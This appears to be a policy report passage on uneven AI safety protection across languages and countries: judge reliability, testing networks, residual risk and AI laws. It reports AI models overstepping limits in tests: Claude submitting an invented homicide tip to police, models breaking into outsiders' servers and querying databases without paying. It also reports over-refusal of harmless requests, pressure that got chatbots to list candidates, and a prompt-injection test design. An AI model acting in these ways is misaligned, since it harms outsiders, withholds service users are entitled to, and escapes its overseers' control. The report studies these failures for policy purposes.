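Scarce text doesn't fully explain where judges fail. Japanese has plenty of text, yet it had the most disagreement in the joint test, while Swahili had little disagreement. The African benchmarks show a clearer link between scarce text and judge errors. Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers per language to label 1,500 replies independently of the judge, GPT-4.1. It agreed with the majority of speakers on 80% of replies in Swahili but only 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Switching to the newer Claude Opus 5 raised average agreement only from 65% to 68%. With errors that large, GPT-5.2's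 gap of 3.5 points could easily be wider than measured, or absent.

Azime and colleagues report higher agreement, between 87% and 96%, but their reviewers were checking labels the judge had already assigned. People tend to accept an answer they are shown. The joint test has the same weakness, because annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

Some AI judges also fail to return a judgment. When Azime and colleagues tried Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge, 36% of its judgments on harmful prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, compared with 5% in English. Dropping those cases would remove a much larger share of the African-language results than of the English ones.

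Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. The four Korean reviewers in the joint test often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. More reviewers per language would at least show how much of a measured gap between languages comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safeguards can also fail people by blocking harmless requests. Someone who can't get an answer about a medicine or a legal document gets worse service, even though the model has produced nothing dangerous.

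A model can answer too many harmful requests and refuse too many harmless ones in the same language. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen refused only 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. The judge sometimes counted other replies as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

English speakers sometimes get worse service. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with neutral prompts about different groups of people. The model refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, which suggests the model was reacting to particular English words. Google's Gemini refused none in either language.

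Outright refusals of medical questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four closed models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 questions, 14 of them in Swahili and Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. This is good evidence that the gap in refusals between languages has shrunk, but it doesn't show whether the answers were equally accurate across languages.

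The problem is more serious in small models that organisations run on their own computers, often to keep sensitive documents private. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested such models on harmless requests that sound risky. Adding a line saying the work took place in a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for requests on sexual topics from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German. Another model, Apertus, became much more cautious in French than in German, so court clerks doing the same job in the two languages could get different service from it.

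Separate safety filters also make mistakes in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that several widely used filters tended to flag harmless prompts in these languages, while others, including the Llama Guard models, more often missed harmful ones. A company that adds one of these filters could make its service worse for some users without making it much safer.

A developer that tries to close the language gap can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. When Aziz and colleagues adapted a rival repair method to the same data, the resulting model refused 52.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. A benchmark that counted only refusals of harmful requests would have scored this as progress. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tests a way of extending safety training to many languages, reports refusals of harmless prompts separately for each language,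 including 16 left out of the training.

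## Who designs and runs international tests?

Singapore and Britain have led every joint test that the international network of AI safety institutes has published, and in each one the lead institutes also ran the models. Other governments translated prompts, checked answers and sometimes wrote new tasks. Kenya, the network's only African member, took on more of the design with each exercise, but there is no record of Kenyan staff running a model. This division affects how evenly testing protects people, because the institutes that design a test decide which harms it covers, and those that control the computers can repeat it when a new model comes out.

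### The network and its exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, notes that the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names by then.

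The network remained interested in uneven protection after it changed its name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
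| February 2025 | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and leaks, UK for cybersecurity |

The institutes ran the two later exercises mainly to improve testing methods, and treated the scores as secondary. The exercises can therefore protect users only if someone applies those methods to models that people use.

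There seems to have been no fourth exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none by October 2026. The network met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes that guidance but doesn't mention a new joint test. Smaller groups have continued testing: Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during routine work, and people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries looked for data leaks in AI apps in English and regional languages. Both projects appear on the page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

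### Promises at New Delhi

Companies made the main new promise on languages. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). They also agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems.

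The commitments are voluntary. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment on languages a massive step forward but fear it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluations, and point out that developers choose their own evaluators under their existing access schemes for researchers.

Governments promised less. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration. It never uses the word "safety", which appeared 15 times in the declaration from the first summit in 2023. A working group did propose an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository to support the testing and deployment of AI systems in the Global South. India is not a member of the network, although the July 2025 exercise tested agents in Hindi and Telugu.

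### Two kinds of authority

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over a test. **Design authority** is the power to decide what to test and how. It includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, and adding tasks, data or languages within those rules. **Infrastructure authority** is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

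The July 2025 exercise shows how much the scoring rules matter. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how the institutes gave two AI agents simulated tools and 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful. Others were harmless but included a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. The agent passed if it ignored the hidden instruction and did the task. It failed if it refused the whole task, just as it would have if it had sent a user's money to a thief. An institute that worried more about theft than about unhelpful agents might have scored those two outcomes differently, but an institute that only contributed tasks could not make that choice alone.

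Adan and colleagues combine the two kinds of authority into four configurations:

| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study run from Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or no infrastructure used | The African research community Masakhane designed a benchmark called Uhura and tested models using free credits from OpenAI |
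| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Uganda's Sunbird AI tested speech recognition on grant-funded processors |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that other institutes had designed |

"Extractive" is a loaded word for some of these cases. For example, Adan and colleagues apply it to Kenya's part in the July 2025 exercise, although Kenyan staff wrote some of the tasks and are credited as co-authors.

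### Twelve African projects

For the first part of their study, Adan and colleagues searched for African AI evaluations carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

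The researchers also rated the independence of the African evaluators in eight of the projects, and gave only two a high rating. One, Sunbird AI, used about 20 hours of processor time paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The other, a South African study of sentiment in tweets called SAfriSenti, had no outside funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Useful work can therefore be cheap, at least for modest models and narrow questions.

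More computing power would not have fixed every case. The Barcelona team trained its ultrasound model on a single ordinary graphics card. The African hospitals collected images, but the Barcelona team designed the method and did the analysis. Adan and colleagues say the barrier was a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

Other teams had difficulty keeping access. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, depended on five separate short-term sources of support. None of the access programmes the projects used offers long-term access that renews automatically, so a team that publishes careful results about this year's models may still be unable to test next year's.

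### Kenya and Canada

In the second part of the study, Adan and colleagues recorded what every member institute did in each of the three joint exercises. The United States did not take part in the last one, so there are 29 records instead of 30. The table counts the exercises in which each institute had a documented role, ran models, or either led or added something new to the design.

| Institute | Any documented role | Ran models | Led or added to the design |
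|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In February 2025, Singapore ran the Kiswahili prompts on its own platform and sent out the replies with an annotation guide. Kenyan staff judged the replies and wrote the analysis for their language. In July, they also wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the simulated tools for them. The exercise had 79 fraud tasks in total. Kenyan staff also translated the tests, annotated the results and helped analyse records from the cybersecurity tests.

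Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring framework. Four institutes added something new to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and Kenya is the only one of them with no record of running models. Kenya also had little control over the automated judges, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Kenya could repeat February's language tests alone and without anyone's permission if it had the computing power, because the institutes published the datasets and metrics in an open-source toolkit and both models had downloadable weights. Repeating the July tests would be harder, because one of the two agents ran on a closed model. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing power.

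Canada's role was similar. Its staff translated and annotated Cantonese in February and Farsi in both February and July, wrote the analyses for those languages, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. There is no record of them running a model, and they contributed less to the design than Kenya did. So a country's income doesn't fully explain who runs the tests.

Income could still be part of the explanation. Kenya, the only member that isn't rich, never ran a model, while eight of the other nine did at least once. But if the two members that ran no models had been chosen at random, there would have been a one in five chance that Kenya was among them. With so few countries, the pattern is weak evidence either way.

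A rich country that only annotates may have chosen to specialise, and can more easily pay for its own tests later than a poor country in the same role. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs.

### How far the evidence goes

Twelve projects are too few to show how common each configuration is, and the researchers could include only projects with good public documentation. Two of the twelve are joint exercises in which Kenya took part, so the two halves of the study overlap. Two more are reviews that didn't run any models.

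Only 22 of the 29 records document a role, because the report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leads and leaves the other seven members' roles unknown. The 22 come from published reports, which may describe the leads' work more fully than other members' work. Kenya or Canada may have run tests that nobody wrote down. The documents also can't show whether an institute wanted to run models but was unable to.

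Adan and colleagues' strongest-sounding finding is that design authority alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence, but they acknowledge that this link is partly built into their definitions. Their scoring guide in fact rules out any other result, because it rates an evaluator as only partly independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. The ratings also depend on how the researchers treat money. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource but a cloud company's credits as only partly its own, although both run out.

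The record of who did what is the better evidence. It shows that the lead institutes both set the rules and ran the models in all three exercises. Kenya had a larger role in design but no documented role in running the tests.

### The case for running tests in one place

A good argument for letting one institute run everything is that if each country tested its own language on its own computers, a gap between Kiswahili and English results might come from different settings instead of the model. Singapore made that much less likely in February 2025 by using one platform and one set of metrics for all ten languages. The network's new guidance also stresses consistent settings and scoring. Dividing the work makes sense too, since Kenya could judge Kiswahili replies and Singapore already had a working platform.

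The savings were probably modest for the fraud and leakage tests. Running all 158 tasks once with two agents in one language takes 316 attempts, and Kenya's ten tasks would have taken 20. Most of the expense is likely in building and maintaining the platform. Cybersecurity tests can need far more computing power, so the cost argument is stronger for them.

Countries can also repeat centrally run tests themselves. Japan and Australia repeated the February tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese on slightly different set-ups to see whether the set-up changed the results. In July, France and South Korea ran their own variations. The main results stayed comparable, and the extra runs gave the network a way to check them.

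Before settling on one run per language, Singapore's team checked whether repeated runs gave consistent results, but Vij and colleagues report those trials only for English, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. A second run in Nairobi would have shown how much the Kiswahili scores vary by chance and given Kenyan staff practice at running the test themselves.

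## Who bears the risk that remains after release?

A joint test can measure how often a model fails in Kiswahili. But two people who face the same failure rate can still face very different risks, depending on how often they use the model and whether they spot a bad answer before acting on it.

It helps to split a group's residual risk into three parts. **Exposure**, *e_g*, is the number of risky encounters that a member of group *g* has with a model in a year, including encounters the person didn't choose. **Chance of failure**, *f_g*, is the share of those encounters in which the safeguards don't prevent an unsafe result. **Ability to recover**, *r_g*, is the share of failures that someone catches or repairs before they do lasting harm. The expected number of lasting harms per person per year is then

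*e_g* × *f_g* × (1 − *r_g*)

When the result is small, it is close to *p_g*, the yearly chance of harm. Severity still needs a separate measure.

Suppose each person in two groups has 10 risky encounters with a model a year, and the model fails in 2% of them. If one group catches 90% of the failures and the other catches 40%, the expected harms per person are 0.02 and 0.12 a year. The second group suffers six times as much harm per person, even though the model's test score is the same for both.

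Safety evaluations mostly measure how likely a model is to fail. Developers can estimate their users' exposure to failures from their own logs, but recovery from harm depends on families, hospitals, election offices and others whose records developers never see.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

Some safeguards are built into the model and others into the service around it, so the chance of failure can depend on how a person accesses the model. The table shows the usual pattern, though services differ.

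| Safeguard | Developer's own app | Another company's app, using the developer's programming interface (API) | Downloaded open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present | Present until someone retrains the model to remove them |
| Default instructions | The developer writes them | The app's maker writes them | Whoever runs the copy writes them |
| Filters and monitoring | The developer's full set | Some of the developer's, plus any the app's maker adds | Only what the operator adds |
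| Bans for abuse | The developer can close the user's account | The developer may see only the app maker's account | The developer has no account to close |
| Repairs to the model | Reach users when the developer updates the app | Reach users when the app's maker switches versions | Reach only people who download a new copy |

Open-weight models differ most from other models because a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded. A developer that finds a serious flaw after release can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to install it. Someone who removes the refusals from a copy may accept the risk, but the victims of an attack made with that copy have no say.

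Open weights also benefit people whom closed services leave out. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and a university can test it in a local language without asking permission. These users can add their own filters, but that takes skill and money. A well-staffed bank may therefore be much better protected than a small charity that downloads the same model.

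### Voting questions

A test before the US midterm elections shows why it matters how people access AI models. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Digital to put common voter questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. The questions covered 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

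The accuracy of answers about voting depended more on the chatbot than on the question. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by NPR.

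Anthropic said the researchers did part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. If Anthropic is right, people who use Claude through another company's app could face an error rate close to one in three. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable, which would mean the additional safeguards on Claude's website did little to make these answers more accurate. A published comparison of the two sets of answers would help settle the dispute.

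NPR also tested whether five chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. All of them declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for voters who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Anthropic said Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to handle such requests better. That update won't automatically help people who use Claude through another company's app.

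Errors appeared in more than one test and through more than one route. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply trusted election data, but their chatbots still made significant errors.

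Around elections, too, people can become more exposed to a model's errors just as those errors become harder to recover from. In a one-week sample in September, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A voter who is given the wrong polling place in September has weeks to find the right one, but on the evening of the election may not have time to correct the mistake and vote.

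People were also much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters probably see less news about those contests, so they are less likely to notice a mistake. Anthropic reported in its review that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, but this would help voters correct a mistake only if they followed the links.

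### Children and other vulnerable users

Children may have more trouble than adults recovering from a bad answer, and recovery is impossible after a suicide. Children have less experience to check an answer against, and a child in distress may be using a chatbot because there is nobody else to ask.

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press describes the cases in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

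OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet upheld the states' claims. Even if the states prove every case, the suits won't show how often such failures happen, because lawsuits start from people who came to harm rather than a random sample of users.

OpenAI's own tests can't be used to answer that question either, because they use deliberately difficult conversations. They also measure how the protections for under-18s work when switched on, but those protections help only the children whom the service recognises as children.

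For example, suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of risky requests with adult settings and 1% with teenage settings, and the service recognises 80% of teenagers. The average failure rate for teenagers would be 1.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%). Testing only the teenage settings would give a rate of 1%, while one teenager in five faced the adult rate of 5%. To judge OpenAI's claim, outsiders would need the recognition rate as well as the test scores. They would also need to know which teenagers the service misses, since those who lie about their age may be the ones looking for harmful content.

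Age is only one source of vulnerability. An adult with delusions may spend hours a day with a chatbot, which increases their exposure, and may trust it more than friends who could correct what it says. An age check won't identify that person. Monitoring whole conversations might, but that means examining very private exchanges, and apps built by companies other than the model's developer may not have such monitoring.

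### People who are not users

A model can also affect people who never use a chatbot. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, had to think up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, had a tip form. On 18 July 2026, Claude used it to submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page had no description of the perpetrator.

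Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions covered several ways to harm an outsider but left out a simple one, submitting forms.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or 8 October by its own. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

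The tip did little damage because it had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned this only when they looked for the tip after Anthropic's call, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Of the three parts, the safeguards failed, and the police website's handling of spam provided the recovery. A smaller police force without a good spam filter might have spent days on the tip or contacted the victim's family.

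Anthropic disclosed the tip along with other actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and considered the real-world impact of all the cases minimal. In one, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server. In another, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

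Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set, which staff found while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

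The search was eventually thorough, but the affected organisation didn't know about the break-in for months, and only Anthropic had the records to explain it. METR's request may have shortened the delay, a practical benefit of outside evaluation that test scores don't measure.

Other testers and developers have had similar incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs of one cyber test. The institute published its report on 4 August, within two weeks of starting the test. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May. Bot Mutiny cites reporting that Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

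Disclosure matters more to outsiders than to users because outsiders often cannot recover without it. A user can at least see a bad answer, but an organisation whose server a model has entered may not know to change its passwords.

### Who got the defensive tools

Organisations that defend computer systems face attackers who may use AI, and their own access to AI affects how well they can protect themselves. Anthropic gave some of them early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The table shows how access changed during 2026.

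| Date | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners gained the preview, including Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | A US export order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5; some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off |
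| Late June | The US government cleared more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| By 10 September | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 |

All eleven outside launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* are based in the United States. The June expansion reached India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, among others, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*. The expansion also added industries the original group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

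It is harder to establish who was refused access, because there seems to be no public list of unsuccessful applicants. ENISA is the best documented case of a defender left waiting, but it lost access because of the American order, as Constantin reported, not because Anthropic had rejected it. European banks were missing from an early list of testers, but that doesn't show whether they had applied.

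Anthropic had a strong case for restricting access. A model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. On 2 June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards later that month supports this caution.

The choice of partners also spread the benefit. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners' fixes to widely used software also reach countries with no Glasswing member.

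But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, a programme with 200 members would reach one in a thousand. The rest have to rely on members to find flaws in the software they use. This works for a popular operating system but not for a records system that a local firm wrote for a few dozen clinics, because no member has a reason to examine the clinics' system. Anthropic's security requirements for members are sensible for such a dangerous tool, but they probably favour organisations that are already well defended.

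Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those models had open weights, nobody could suspend it as Anthropic suspended Mythos 5. The value of the head start therefore depended on how many flaws people could fix before attackers had comparable tools.

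By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and fixing them as the bottleneck. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these flaws therefore had a recorded fix.

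That figure probably understates the repairs. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still listed as unfixed. The ledger may also cover different flaws from the partners' count, so the two can't be combined into a repair rate for the whole programme. Still, reporting a flaw doesn't help defenders until someone fixes it.

A fix can even increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A rural clinic, for example, may have to wait for a contractor's next visit. Restricted release was a reasonable way to gain time, but the clinic could use that time only if someone helped it install the fixes. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the fixes.

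### Missing evidence by region

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. The voting tests covered American elections, Anthropic's figures on election use covered American conversations, and the state suits concern American consumers. Claude's error rate on voting questions in Michigan can't be applied to Kenya or Brazil, where the model may have worse sources and the election authority may publish corrections in a form the chatbot misses.

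Evidence about bystanders is no better. Bot Mutiny mentions that OpenAI agents broke into some Australian government websites, so such incidents cross borders. Anthropic said in October that some of the websites its models had misused belonged to US government agencies. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, so outsiders can't count the cases by country. Free Press Journal names seven countries in the Glasswing expansion, none of them in Africa or Latin America, though others in the group might be.

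The anonymised usage data that developers promised at the New Delhi summit would help estimate users' exposure if it were broken down by country. It would not show how often the models fail in each country, how long a clinic takes to install a fix, or whether anyone told a server's owner that an AI agent had accessed it.

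## What testing do laws require, and whom do they protect?

None of the main rules in Europe, the United States or China requires developers to produce separate safety results for different languages or countries, though such a requirement could provide some of the missing evidence. Most of these rules aim to prevent catastrophes. The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models, though its code of practice excuses developers in two situations. California makes large developers publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. The US federal scheme is voluntary. China requires a test before a chatbot opens to the public but lets the company run the test itself.

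The most demanding American text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), is still a bill. The table compares it with the rules that governments have adopted.

| Rule and status | Who has to test | Outside testers | What the public sees | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice.** Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers a year later | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The code requires them, with two exceptions. The developer appoints them, and the code names no other payer | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
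| **California's SB 53.** In force since January 2026 | Large developers, as their own safety plans provide | Optional, but the developer discloses its use of them | The safety plan and a report on each new model | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act.** Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Optional | The safety plan | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
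| **Executive Order 14409.** In force since June 2026 | Nobody, but developers can volunteer | The government does the testing | Nothing | None | None |
| **FRONTIER Act.** In committee | Large developers, with more duties for the largest | Required. The developer chooses and pays | Summaries and redacted reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
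| **China's generative AI measures.** In force since August 2023 | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Optional. The provider can hire one | A register of approved services | Illegal content, promptly | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### When the EU code calls for an outsider

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice, in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). A company that doesn't follow the code can show compliance with the Act in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and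 xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The code pays particular attention to four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation (ALLAI, 2025). Besides running its own tests, a company that has signed the code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies.

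The first is that the model is "similarly safe" to another model that has already been through the process. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends on benchmark scores and on how alike the two models are. A smaller and cheaper version of an existing model might qualify because it can do less damage, but a model clearly more capable than anything before it shouldn't.

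That makes sense for biological weapons, but cheaper models can have much wider gaps in their safeguards between languages, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Yoruba. So the models least likely to be tested by outsiders may include some whose safeguards most need checking in other languages.

The second excuse is that the company couldn't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Since few organisations can do this work, a company could search in good faith and still find none. It could also fail because it offered too little time or money, and a regulator would need to see the terms of the call to tell which had happened.

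Evaluators who are admitted are entitled to extensive access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists examples of what a company should provide: activations, gradients, word probabilities, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. However, Charnock and colleagues find the code's wording too vague.

The code's deadlines for a first report on an incident depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day limit, though a company could dispute whether it had to report at all, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and that breach involved AI still in development.

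### The breach that California's law didn't cover

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for failing to follow it. This makes formerly voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

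The Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The OpenAI agents were undergoing an evaluation at the time, and nobody was physically hurt.

OpenAI also set the terms of the only outside investigation. The three researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A reporting duty would have guaranteed that a public authority heard about the breach, but by itself it would not have changed those terms.

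New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside evaluator.

### A classified test that companies can decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

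The order forbids using this scheme to create a compulsory licence. But ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic. A developer could therefore lose the right to sell a model to most of the world even if it had no duty to submit the model for testing.

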